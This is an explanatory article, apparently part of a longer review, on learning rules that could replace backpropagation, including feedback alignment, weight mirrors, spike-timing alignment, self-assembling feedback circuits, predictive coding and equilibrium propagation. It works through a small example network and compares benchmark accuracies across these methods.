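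For a small step, the output changes by approximately −ηe(|h|² + b·v), where h is the list of hidden activities. The term |h|² comes from the update to v, which is correct and always helps. The term b·v comes from the update to w, and it helps only if the feedback weights and the output weights point in broadly the same direction. At the start |h|² is 0.5 and b·v is −1, so their sum is negative and the loss rises. Backpropagation would replace b·v with v·v, which is 5.

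The recovery happens because the mistaken updates leave a trace in the forward weights. Every update to w adds a multiple of b, so the hidden activities come to resemble b. Every update to v adds a multiple of those activities, so v comes to resemble b too. In this network b·w changes by −ηe|b|² at each step and b·v by −ηe(b·w). For very small steps, it follows that

b·v − (b·w)² / (2|b|²) = constant

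As the magnitude of b·w grows, b·v must increase too, whatever the sign of the error. Training therefore changes the forward weights in a way that makes the random feedback useful.

The loss can fall without v fully aligning with b. If the run continues until the loss reaches zero, v settles near (1.85, 1.15), still 77° from b, and the second hidden neuron receives an error of the wrong sign throughout. The combined movement of the two neurons still lowers the loss once the angle is below 90°.

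Robertson and Koyejo (2023), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, derive a conservation law for feedback alignment methods that links changes in the weights to how alignment with the gradient is maintained. *Align, then memorise* (2021) describes two phases of learning in shallow networks, an alignment phase in which the weights adapt to the feedback, followed by one in which the network fits the data.

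If this explanation is right, random feedback should be useless in a network whose forward weights cannot change. *LoCA* (2026) describes a method for adapting a language model while its main weights stay frozen. In this setting, random feedback had an average cosine similarity of about −0.005 to the true gradient, which is effectively no alignment. A feedback map fitted to the frozen model during one backward pass reached 0.3 to 0.5 on the data used for fitting.

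The worked network also shows a drawback of feedback alignment. The alignment came from growth in w, whose entries more than doubled in five steps, and in a deep network such growth could compound from layer to layer. *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss* (2026) therefore proposes judging feedback alignment by the stability of its scale as well as by its accuracy and its angle to the gradient.

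### Direct feedback and the trouble with images

Feedback alignment still sends errors down one layer at a time. In the same year, Arild Nøkland proposed *direct feedback alignment*, which sends the output error e straight to every hidden layer through that layer's own random matrix:

δ = f′(a) ⊙ (B e)

The symbol ⊙ means that each neuron's slope multiplies its own entry. With one hidden layer, as in the worked network, the two methods are identical. In a deeper network, all layers can update at once as soon as the forward pass produces the output, without waiting for a backward pass. The random matrices need not be independent. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) used one shared matrix for all layers and found that separate matrices did no better on CIFAR-10.

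Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, compared these methods with backpropagation on small networks. Some were fully connected, with every neuron in a layer linked to every neuron in the next, and others were *convolutional*, which means that they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. These are test accuracies in percent:

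| Training method | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional | CIFAR-100, convolutional |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Backpropagation | 98.73 | 54.09 | 74.66 | 44.22 |
| Feedback alignment | 98.36 | 52.18 | 71.05 | 35.00 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 98.21 | 51.32 | 69.34 | 34.53 |

On handwritten digits the choice of method hardly matters. On CIFAR-100, random feedback loses more than nine points, even though the network is shallow.

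Convolution makes the problem worse. Written out in full, the weight matrix of a convolutional layer consists mostly of zeros and repeated entries. The forward weights must keep this pattern, and an arbitrary random matrix doesn't have it, so there is much less room for the alignment that let the worked network learn. *Align, then memorise* contrasts direct feedback's success in training transformers, the networks behind language models, with its well-known failure on convolutional networks. The success was partial because, as Caillon and colleagues point out, those transformers still needed backpropagation inside their attention layers, which combine information from different words.

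### The ImageNet test of 2018

Another candidate by 2018 was *target propagation*, which sends desired activities backward instead of errors. Each layer has a second network that learns to invert it by estimating which input would have produced a given output. The algorithm starts from a better output and passes it down through these inverses to give every layer a target. Each layer then adjusts its own weights to bring its activity closer to that target.

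In the worked network, the output is −0.5 and should be 1. The smallest change in the hidden activities that corrects this is (0.3, 0.6), so an ideal inverse would set the hidden target at (0.8, 0.1). With output weights of 1 and 2, these activities give 1. The method needs no copy of v, but it must learn a good inverse of v while the forward weights are changing. Layers also discard information, so an exact inverse often does not exist. A later variant, *Forward Target Propagation* (2025), has no backward pass. Its updates matched those of backpropagation less closely when its targets were further from the current activities.

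Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Hinton, tested both families on ImageNet in 2018. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, target propagation failed, and feedback alignment reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. The gap was concentrated in deep and convolutional networks. The experiment tested only fixed random feedback and learned inverses, and nothing in the biology requires feedback connections to stay fixed. Even so, many researchers for a while treated the results as conclusive about learning without weight transport.

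### Letting the backward weights learn

Mohamed Akrout and colleagues published two ways of training the backward weights in 2019, and neither reads the forward weights directly.

In a *weight mirror*, the neurons of one layer fire at random during a separate phase, and the next layer responds through the forward weights. Each backward synapse then strengthens in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. If the hidden neurons of the network in the worked example receive independent noise ξ₁ and ξ₂ with variance σ², the output moves by v₁ξ₁ + v₂ξ₂. When this is multiplied by ξ₁ and averaged, the ξ₁ξ₂ term vanishes and σ²v₁ remains. Multiplying by ξ₂ instead gives σ²v₂, so the feedback weights grow in the ratio 1 to 2, like the output weights. Ikemoto's method relies on the same statistical fact but takes its measurements during ordinary operation.

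The other rule goes back to a 1994 paper by John Kolen and Jordan Pollack. It gives a forward weight and its backward partner the same learning update, and makes both decay at the same rate λ:

Δv = −ηeh − λv,  Δb = −ηeh − λb

The learning update is the same for both weights, so it cancels in their difference, v − b, which is multiplied by 1 − λ at every step. With the starting values used above, the second pair of weights initially differs by 3. If each step removes 1% of every weight, that difference falls to about 1.1 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 500.

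Both rules nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, Al Mubasher and Awad report an error of 23.4% for weight mirrors and 23.9% for the Kolen-Pollack rule, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation. The 2018 failure therefore had more to do with poor agreement between the two sets of weights than with any need to copy them. But in 2020, Daniel Kunin and colleagues found that weight mirrors required laborious tuning that did not carry over from one architecture to another. They proposed a more robust local rule, but it fell further behind backpropagation as networks got deeper.

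Despite these successes, both rules still send errors back layer by layer, so they save no time on a computer, which can read the forward weights directly. They are also difficult to justify biologically, because weight mirrors need a special noise phase and the Kolen-Pollack rule assumes that two physically separate synapses change by exactly the same amount.

### Calibrating direct feedback

Caillon and colleagues address the engineers' complaint and set biology aside. Their method, GrAPE, keeps direct feedback's parallel updates but uses a version of the forward gradient to correct the feedback matrices during training. For each layer, GrAPE multiplies a random perturbation of the activities (or of the weights, if there are fewer of them) by the output's response to it, which gives a rough estimate of the layer's effect on the output. GrAPE then moves the feedback matrix one step toward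 this estimate and applies the ordinary direct-feedback update.

In the worked network, the hidden layer's true effect on the output is v = (1, 2). Suppose the random perturbation p is (1, −1), the same as the bad feedback weights used earlier. The output changes by 1 − 2 = −1, and multiplying this change by the perturbation gives an estimate of (−1, 1). The estimate is poor, but its angle with v is 72°, compared with 108° for the perturbation itself. An estimate made this way never points against v, because its inner product with v is (v·p)², which cannot be negative.

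Caillon and colleagues prove more generally that the expected cosine similarity between a single estimate and the true effect is above zero. The guaranteed minimum is small, at most about 0.025 for a layer of 1,000 neurons, so GrAPE relies on averaging over a batch. The guarantee also applies only to the estimate, so the feedback matrix can still be wrong even if it is moderately close to the estimate and the estimate is moderately close to the true effect.

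On the small networks in the table above, GrAPE scored 53.4% on CIFAR-10 with the fully connected network and 73.1% with the convolutional one, recovering most of the accuracy that direct feedback had lost relative to backpropagation. On CIFAR-100 the convolutional network reached 38.0%, 3.5 points better than direct feedback and 6.2 points worse than backpropagation. Caillon and colleagues also used GrAPE to train transformers and the deeper image networks VGG-16, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, and it narrowed the gap with backpropagation there too.

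GrAPE's scores on very deep networks depend partly on backpropagation. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), the method can run one true backpropagation step on a single small batch to correct accumulated drift. This step adds almost no computation and brings GrAPE's scores much closer to backpropagation's. It also improves plain direct feedback. GrAPE's main practical advantage would be speed, because its parallel updates should shorten training on suitable machines, but so far the only timings are preliminary and come from a small transformer.

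*Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that when a network predicts as well as its input allows, its remaining errors are unrelated to anything that can be computed from the input, including the activity of its own hidden neurons. If a neuron tends to be active when the network underrates the class "cat", the network could still use that neuron's activity to improve its predictions.

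Each hidden layer therefore keeps a running average R of the products of its activities and the output error, and it changes its weights so as to shrink R. The signal for neuron i is

qᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢₖ δₖ

where δₖ is the predicted probability of class k minus the correct value. This has the form of direct feedback, except that a measured correlation takes the place of a random matrix. A task with 10 classes supplies only 10 error numbers, which is few for a layer with hundreds of neurons. Uzun and colleagues therefore also broadcast copies of the error that they have multiplied by the network's own predicted probabilities, which triples the number of signals.

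On CIFAR-10, the expanded version scored 70.0%, compared with 65.3% for direct feedback alignment and 78.5% for backpropagation. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the scores were 31.4%, 17.5% and 39.9%. The method is a large improvement over random feedback, but backpropagation benefits more from better architectures. With a wide 20-layer residual network, an extended version of the method reached 75.9% and backpropagation 94.5%, a gap more than twice as large as in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The theory also describes what is true once a network predicts optimally, but does not prove that the local updates will make it do so.

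### Matching weights by the timing of spikes

The biological objection to the Kolen-Pollack rule is that no two synapses are alike. Two synapses that receive the same signals may change by different amounts, and a synapse of a given strength affects some neurons more than others. In *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients*, Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2025) call this the problem of transporting weight *updates*. Their solution, spike-based alignment learning, was published in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

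Two neurons, i and j, are connected in both directions and also fire at random because of background noise. If the connection from i to j is stronger, a spike in i tends to trigger a spike in j soon afterward, while a spike in j has less effect on i. Over many spikes, i fires shortly before j more often than j fires shortly before i. This asymmetry is available at both synapses because they join the same two neurons.

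Under the learning rule, a synapse weakens when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron and strengthens when the order is reversed, with the closest pairs of spikes counting most. This is the opposite of the usual timing-dependent form of Hebb's rule. When two neurons are connected in both directions, the stronger synapse produces more spike pairs in the order that weakens it and strengthens the other, so the two converge on their average. If only the backward synapse follows the rule, it tracks the forward one. The quantity that converges is the effect each neuron has on the other, so the rule also compensates for differences between the neurons. The rule would fail without noise, because a weak synapse would hardly ever influence the timing of a spike.

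Gierlich and colleagues compared spike-based alignment learning with the Kolen-Pollack rule in a network of seven randomly firing neurons that had to reproduce a given pattern of activity. When they made the synapses respond unequally to the same signals, the weights in the two directions drifted apart. Spike-based alignment learning corrected the drift and improved learning, whereas the weight decay in the Kolen-Pollack rule made the results worse at every noise level.

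In another test, a cortical circuit model with a chain of two neurons had to learn to behave like an identical chain with fixed weights. About half of the runs started with a feedback weight of the wrong sign. Fixed random feedback often drove the weights away from their correct values. The network in the worked example recovered from a wrong sign because its other neuron could compensate, but in a chain with one neuron per layer, there is no other neuron in the layer to do this. With spike-based alignment learning, the feedback weight changed sign after about five epochs, and the forward weights then reversed direction and reached their targets.

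The largest test used a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. These are test accuracies in percent, including those on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backpropagation | 83.8 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Spike-based alignment learning | 79.6 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Kolen-Pollack | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
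| Feedback alignment | 69.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 |

The new rule recovered about 10 of the 14 points that random feedback lost on CIFAR-10. It applied only to the fully connected layers, while the convolutional layers kept their random feedback, so a better match in the fully connected layers could not have closed the gap completely.

The set-up was less biological than the rule's name suggests. An ordinary network without spikes learned to classify the images. Between epochs, the experimenters copied its weights into a spiking network, let the backward weights align there, and copied the aligned weights back to the ordinary network. This is a sensible way to compare alignment rules because everything else stays the same, but it does not show that a spiking network can learn CIFAR-10 by itself. Gierlich and colleagues estimate that alignment would add a modest 320 seconds per epoch in a physical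 system that needs about 5,000 seconds to process the 50,000 training images.

The match is also imperfect under more realistic conditions. In the basic model, each spike has a constant effect on the receiving neuron for a fixed time. If the effect rises and fades, as in real neurons, and the two neurons have different background firing rates, the two weights settle at somewhat different values but still have the same sign, which earlier work had identified as the most important requirement. The rule can also work under Dale's law if each neuron has an additional, indirect inhibitory route to its partner, so that its total effect can change sign while the sign of each synapse stays fixed.

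Backpropagation did best in every comparison in the table. In University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), Mihai Petrovici, who leads the group, says, "Our goal is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers." The group wants to understand how a network can learn when each connection uses only the information available to it, and to build machines that don't have to move large amounts of data over long distances. Analogue chips are an obvious use because their components vary and drift.

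### A feedback circuit that assembles itself

All the methods so far assume that each neuron in the forward path already has a designated partner in the backward path. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026), in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, argue that a theory of learning in the brain should also explain where this circuit comes from. Qianli Liao is quoted in Michalowski's *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (2026) as saying, "The brain has to organize itself." The MIT group calls its research programme self-assembling learning (SAL), which is different from the Bern group's spike-based alignment learning, also abbreviated SAL.

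The MIT circuit has a forward stream of neurons, which processes the input, and a backward stream, which carries the error. Four sets of connections link each pair of neighbouring layers:

- W runs forward within the forward stream.
- W̄ runs backward within the backward stream.
- V runs from the forward stream to the backward stream.
- V̄ runs from the backward stream to the forward stream.

All four sets of weights start at random and learn. Each synapse changes in proportion to the activity of its sending neuron multiplied by a signal that its receiving neuron gets through other synapses, minus a small decay. For W, this signal is the error that arrives through V̄. If V and V̄ are fixed one-to-one links and the backward stream uses the forward neurons' slopes, three older methods are special cases. A fixed random W̄ gives feedback alignment, a learning W̄ gives the Kolen-Pollack rule,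 and an exact copy of the forward weights gives backpropagation.

According to the paper's theorem, if the two streams are well enough aligned, the update to W is approximately the gradient descent update multiplied by a matrix H = V̄V̄ᵀ, where V̄ᵀ is V̄ with its rows and columns exchanged. H can stretch or shrink the gradient g in various directions but cannot reverse it, because g·Hg equals |V̄ᵀg|², which is again a square and so cannot be negative. Since V̄ is learned, the network in effect learns its own step sizes.

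V and V̄ receive matching updates and decay together, so by the Kolen-Pollack argument they converge if they learn at the same rate. The circuit also needs the backward stream as a whole to come to match the forward one. This is an unproved assumption, although the mismatch usually shrank in stable runs. The equal-rate condition fits poorly with tuning experiments, in which the circuit worked best when V̄ learned fastest and V slowest.

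Liao, Ziyin and colleagues tested the circuit on seven sets of images. Besides those already mentioned, they used chest X-rays (ChestMNIST), tissue samples (PathMNIST) and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The accuracies, in percent, are averages over five runs:

| Dataset | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Weight mirror | Kolen-Pollack | Self-assembling circuit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
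| CIFAR-10 | 50.36 | 47.85 | 49.35 | 48.16 | 51.91 |
| MNIST | 98.44 | 97.80 | 98.40 | 98.45 | 98.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.63 | 85.41 | 88.34 | 88.52 | 88.86 |
| ChestMNIST | 73.26 | 70.44 | 70.14 | 71.03 | 73.21 |
| PathMNIST | 70.11 | 69.90 | 70.00 | 69.51 | 70.23 |
| SVHN | 78.20 | 78.03 | 78.08 | 78.20 | 78.50 |
| STL-10 | 41.00 | 39.29 | 39.48 | 40.32 | 41.50 |

The circuit beats backpropagation on six of the seven. But the networks are small and fully connected, and a CIFAR-10 score of 51.9% is very low. The convolutional network in the Bern experiments reached 83.8% with backpropagation, and the residual network of Uzun and colleagues reached 94.5%.

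Networks this small are also a weak test of a learning rule. On SVHN, all five methods, including feedback alignment, finish within half a point of one another. In the Bern group's larger network, feedback alignment trailed backpropagation by 9.5 points on the same images. When random feedback and exact gradients score about the same on a benchmark, a 0.3-point lead there is weak evidence of how a method would perform on ImageNet, where random feedback failed badly in 2018.

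The circuit's lead of about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 is probably real, since it is larger than the variation between runs. But it doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit assigns credit better than backpropagation. The circuit's matrix H rescales the gradient, as Adam does, while the baseline used stochastic gradient descent. The researchers also searched 64 combinations of learning rates for their rule and describe no comparable search for backpropagation.

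Depth is another open question. With three hidden layers, training on CIFAR-10 was stable for all 50 epochs. With four hidden layers and otherwise identical settings, one run diverged. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues chose that run to illustrate a failure, and say that adjusting the learning rates can often restore stability. They also trained a network with eight hidden layers on SVHN, so four layers are not a hard limit. In the failed run, V and V̄ stayed well matched while the mismatch between the two streams grew in some layers, so training broke down in the part of the alignment that has not been proved.

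The paper is more persuasive about its main subject, whether such a circuit can form at all. When only W could learn, the CIFAR-10 network did no better than a linear model, at about 40% accuracy. Letting V̄ learn as well raised this to roughly 46%, and all four sets of connections had to learn to match backpropagation. Accuracy also improved when the backward stream was larger than the forward one, and was best with about five to eight times as many connections. The brain has a similar imbalance in places. For example, the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, receives about ten times as many connections from the visual cortex as from the retina.

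The circuit still needs two separate streams from the start, which can influence each other's learning without driving each other's activity, and it runs the forward pass before the backward one. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio, 2025), by two members of the group and a colleague, argues that much looser wiring would do. In their theory, almost any circuit whose synapses combine two signals in this way will approximate gradient learning, provided that the synapses settle into a stable state and the neurons agree on the direction of learning. A neuron with the wrong sign would climb the gradient instead of descending it. Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio trained 100 networks with four hidden layers, each with a random 70% of the possible connections, and measured how closely the updates came to agree with the true gradient.

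The proposals predict different synaptic changes during learning. Fixed random feedback requires only the forward synapses to change, while the self-assembling circuit requires changes in all four sets of connections. Synapses in the outermost layer of the mouse cortex, where many feedback connections arrive, do change in adult animals, and they change more during learning. This counts against fixed feedback as a general account of the cortex, though Liao, Ziyin and colleagues think it may suit the cerebellum, where each Purkinje cell receives its own climbing fibre. Weight mirrors and the Kolen-Pollack rule also require feedback synapses to change, so experimenters would also have to find learning in the connections between the two streams to distinguish the self-assembling circuit from them.

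## Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

In the methods described so far, each neuron's activity stays fixed after the forward pass while the error travels back separately. In predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, the error changes the activities. The network settles into a state that fits both the input and the correct output, and each synapse then changes according to signals at its two ends. Under some conditions, this update is exactly the one backpropagation would compute. The drawback is that an ordinary computer has to simulate the settling step by step for every batch of examples.

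### Settling first, learning second

Predictive coding began as a theory of vision. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that each area of the visual cortex predicts the activity of the area below it. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz used the idea to train ordinary layered networks, with the predictions running from the input towards the output. Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks*, give the standard form. Each layer k has activities hₖ that are free to move, and its prediction error is

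εₖ = hₖ − f(Wₖ hₖ₋₁)

where Wₖ holds the weights into that layer. The *energy* is half the sum of all the squared errors:

E = ½ Σₖ |εₖ|²

During training, the input layer is held at the data and the output layer at the target, which is called *clamping*. The layers in between move downhill in energy, in steps of size λ:

hₖ ← hₖ + λ [−εₖ + Wₖ₊₁ᵀ (f′ₖ₊₁ ⊙ εₖ₊₁)]

The first term pulls a layer towards what the layer before it predicts, and the second pushes it towards activities that would predict the next layer better. Once the activities stop moving, the weights take one step down the same energy:

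ΔWₖ = η (f′ₖ ⊙ εₖ) hₖ₋₁ᵀ

This is a local rule, provided that the circuit has separate neurons to represent the errors.

In the small worked network, the hidden activities start at (0.5, −0.5) and the output is clamped at 1. At first, the only error is at the output, where the target minus the prediction is 1.5. As the network settles, the hidden activities move to (0.75, 0), the output error shrinks to 0.25, and errors of (0.25, 0.5) appear in the hidden layer. The energy falls from 1.125 to 0.1875. With λ = 0.1, the hidden activities cover 99% of the distance to their final values in five steps.

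The resulting update to the hidden weights w is proportional to (0.25, 0.5), a sixth of backpropagation's (1.5, 3). The update to the output weights v points in a different direction, (0.1875, 0) compared with backpropagation's (0.75, −0.75). Backpropagation lowers the second output weight because the neuron below it had an activity of −0.5, whereas predictive coding does not change that weight because the neuron has settled at 0.

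The settling equation contains Wᵀ, so predictive coding also has a weight transport problem. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) answer with the Kolen-Pollack argument, which applies because the forward and backward synapses receive the same update. The Bern group's objection that no two real synapses respond alike also applies here.

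### When the update equals backpropagation's

The two methods give different results in the worked network because settling changes the activities and shrinks the output error. The known proofs of equivalence assume conditions that either prevent this change in the activities or stop it from affecting the equivalence.

One way is to make the teaching signal extremely weak, so that the activities hardly move. Whittington and Bogacz's 2017 result and equilibrium propagation both use this approach. Another way is to stop settling early. After one settling step of 0.1, the hidden errors in the worked network are (0.15, 0.3), a tenth of backpropagation's (1.5, 3), and the mismatch appears only later. In 2020, Song and others made the match exact by changing the weights during the first few steps. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley instead froze every prediction at its forward-pass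 value. The output error then stays at 1.5, and the hidden errors settle at backpropagation's values of (1.5, 3).

Each condition is hard to reconcile with real brain tissue. A frozen prediction brings back the problem of stored activations. Stopping early requires a clock to time learning at the synapses. A very weak signal is easily lost in noise, and *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* notes that learning signals strongly influence neural activity in living animals. The strength of this influence is adjustable in the paper's model, which learns in a way similar to backpropagation when the influence is weak and learns towards target activities when it is strong.

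A fourth condition concerns the shape of the network. In a linear network, where each layer only multiplies and adds, the settled energy has a closed form:

E = ½ rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here r is the output error before settling, and S is the identity matrix plus, for each hidden layer, a term measuring how strongly that layer acts on the output. In the worked network, S = 1 + 1² + 2² = 6, which gives the factor of a sixth. If S were the identity, the energy would equal the ordinary loss and the two methods would agree.

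In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) proved that this happens in linear residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to the one before, if the weights are scaled suitably and the network is much wider than it is deep. At the start of training, the two gradients agreed well once the width was around 32 times the depth, but in large networks the agreement broke down as training went on. In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) extended the theory and found close agreement in wide convolutional networks and transformers. This condition is the least artificial of the four because the brain is also much wider than it is deep, although the theory still requires a particular scaling of the weights.

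### Free and nudged states

A much older family of methods compares two settled states. In *contrastive Hebbian learning*, the network settles once with only its input clamped (the free state) and once with the correct output clamped as well (the clamped state). Each synapse strengthens in proportion to the product of its two neurons' activities in the clamped state and weakens in proportion to their product in the free state. If the network's prediction is already right, the two states are identical and the synapses don't change. Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung proved in 2003 that this rule matches backpropagation in a layered network with weak feedback connections. O'Reilly's account of the cortex, in which synapses respond to a change in activity over time, comes from the same tradition.

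*Equilibrium propagation*, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, replaces the clamp with a slight nudge. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, describe it for any system that settles to a stationary point of an energy E, a state in which small changes in activity leave the energy unchanged. The system first settles freely. The loss, or cost C, then joins the energy with a small weight β:

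F = E + βC

The system settles again, this time with its output slightly closer to the target. Write h(β) for the nudged state, h(0) for the free one and θ for the weights. The gradient is

∇C = lim (β→0) (1/β) [∂F/∂θ at h(β) − ∂F/∂θ at h(0)]

To prove this, let F* be the value of F in the settled state. Because small changes in activity don't affect F there, F* changes with β at the rate C and with θ at the rate ∂F/∂θ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the rate at which C changes with θ equals the rate at which ∂F/∂θ changes with β. At β = 0, the first rate is the gradient, and we can measure the second by nudging the system.

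In a *Hopfield network*, whose neurons influence each other through symmetric connections, the formula becomes a contrastive Hebbian rule:

Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β) [hᵢ(β) hⱼ(β) − hᵢ(0) hⱼ(0)]

Any finite nudge gives only an approximate gradient. Using the predictive coding energy in the worked network and β = 0.01, the formula gives (−1.415, −2.830) for the hidden weights, about 6% smaller than the true (−1.5, −3). Nudging once towards the target and once away from it, then taking half the difference, gives (−1.505, −3.011), an error of under 0.4%. The error of this *centred* scheme shrinks with β², compared with β for a single nudge, but the network has to settle to a second nudged state.

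Partial clamping moves the output a fraction β of the way to the target. Kerjan and colleagues note that its updates do not generally follow the gradient of any cost, even as β goes to zero.

### Accuracy, depth and settling steps

Pinchetti and colleagues wrote their 2024 benchmark because earlier work had mostly used small tasks and incompatible tests. They tried several versions of predictive coding on the same networks, including full clamping, nudging in either direction, and *incremental* predictive coding, which updates the weights at every settling step. The table gives the best version's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for each network. The VGG networks are plain convolutional networks, and the number in each name is the number of layers.

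| Network | Best predictive coding | Backpropagation | Settling steps tried |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-5 | 89.47 | 89.43 | 4–8 |
| VGG-7 | 88.40 | 89.91 | 8–12 |
| VGG-9 | 87.19 | 90.02 | 9–18 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.44 | 93.21 | 6–24 |

Predictive coding performs as well as backpropagation with five layers but gets worse with each increase in depth, whereas backpropagation does by far the best with ResNet-18, the deepest of the four networks. Settling also slows training. An epoch took 5.33 seconds with predictive coding and 1.61 with backpropagation for VGG-5 on CIFAR-100, and 54.6 and 7.59 seconds respectively for VGG-7 on Tiny ImageNet. Pinchetti and colleagues had limited the number of steps to keep training times comparable, so longer settling might have raised the scores but would have made training even slower.

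Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) traced much of the problem with depth to the settling equation in *ePC*. After a forward pass, all the error is at the output, and it moves back one layer per step. Each move multiplies it by the step size λ, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the first signal to reach a layer ten places down has shrunk by a factor of at least ten billion. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away a change that small. In a 20-layer linear network, the signal needed nearly 100 steps to reach the first layer, and some deep nonlinear networks needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly. If training stops the settling sooner, the early layers may learn nothing.

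Their remedy is to update the errors directly and recompute the activities from them. The network settles to the same state, and in the 20-layer test it did so over 100 times faster. ResNet-18 then scored 92.17% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.36% for backpropagation. But each settling step consists of a forward pass followed by a backpropagation of the output error, so this version gives up locality and cannot use less computation than backpropagation. Goemaere and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present their method as a fast simulator for circuits that would settle physically. Umais Zahid, Qinghai Guo and Zafeirios Fountas had already pointed out the limit in a 2023 critical evaluation.

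In *μPC*, Innocenti and colleagues kept the local settling but trained much deeper networks, fully connected residual ones with up to 128 layers. They borrowed a scaling scheme from backpropagation that shrinks each layer's contribution as the network gets wider and deeper, which keeps the signal from exploding or vanishing in the forward pass. They used as many settling steps as there were hidden layers. The networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST within five epochs and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, in under fifteen. Learning rates tuned on a shallow network also worked on a deep one, which saves a good deal of tuning.

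This is an advance in stability, but the added depth did not improve accuracy. Pinchetti and colleagues' network with three hidden layers had scored 98.3% and 89.6% on the same two tests with standard predictive coding. The scaling also did not fix the settling process. The energy still curved far more steeply in some directions than in others, which forces small steps and slow progress. This unevenness worsened with depth and during training. Performance fell with only one settling step, and fell further in deeper networks.

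Later work has continued trying to move the error through the network faster. *Error Highways (2026)* adds feedback connections that skip layers. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks (2026)* combines Goemaere and colleagues' method with predictions that run both up and down the network.

In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues trained a ten-layer convolutional network, VGG10, on full-size ImageNet, the largest-scale result so far. They applied equilibrium propagation to a predictive coding network, whose free state can be computed with a forward pass instead of by letting the network settle. The best earlier results for equilibrium propagation used ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, on which Timothy Nest and Maxence Ernoult reached an error of 54.0% in 2024.

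| Training method for VGG10 | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) | Time on one GPU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backpropagation | 32.35 | 12.20 | 36 hours |
| Centred nudging | 33.81 | 13.23 | 18 days |
| One nudge, direction chosen at random | 34.73 | 14.02 | 10 days |

Each nudged state took ten iterations, and each iteration updated the even layers and then the odd ones. A signal therefore crosses two layers per iteration and reaches the input after five. The state had stabilised by the tenth. The nudged state often had a higher energy than the free one, although settling is usually described as a descent in energy. This does not affect the proof, which requires only a stationary point.

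The comparison is careful, since both methods used the same architecture and the experimenters first tuned the settings common to both. It shows that a network can learn ImageNet through repeated settling with only a small loss of accuracy. However, the result does not meet the test that Al Mubasher and Awad set for a strictly local rule. Centred nudging took twelve times as long as backpropagation, though better-optimised code would probably narrow the gap. The settling also sends errors back through the forward weights. VGG10 is an old-fashioned design, much shallower than the ResNet-50 used to test weight mirrors, and nobody has yet trained a network as deep as ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way.

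*PotentialEP (2026)* applies equilibrium propagation to models that generate CIFAR-10-sized images. It also tests whether the settled state depends on starting from a forward pass, which a physical circuit would not have. From random starting activities, one settling sweep failed, but five sweeps and 60 sweeps both gave the same result as starting from a forward pass.

A device that settles by its own physics would not have to simulate these steps. Experimenters have trained resistor networks and other physical systems with equilibrium propagation, but only at very small scales. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks could run efficiently on such hardware.

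### Less interference between weight changes

An engineer with an ordinary computer would have no reason to use these methods if they only approximated backpropagation with more computation. Song and colleagues argue that approximating backpropagation is the wrong goal, and that the changes in activity earlier researchers tried to suppress are what make the learning good. In what they call *prospective configuration*, the network first finds the activities it should have after learning, then changes its weights to produce them.

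In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. A small network can represent this with one input, one hidden neuron and two outputs, with every activity and weight equal to 1. The target is 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

Backpropagation sends the error of −1 from the sound output to the hidden neuron and lowers the weight into that neuron, which also weakens the prediction of smell. For a small learning step, the smell output drops by half as much as the sound output, even though the prediction of smell was correct. In predictive coding, the hidden neuron first settles at 2/3. This leaves the smell output with a positive error of 1/3, so the weight from the hidden neuron to the smell output rises. That offsets most of the drop in the smell output, which falls by only a seventh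 as much as the sound output.

Song and colleagues measure this interference by *target alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the actual change in the outputs and the change needed. In the bear example, it is 0.89 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding. In randomly generated networks, backpropagation's alignment fell with depth, while predictive coding's stayed much higher.

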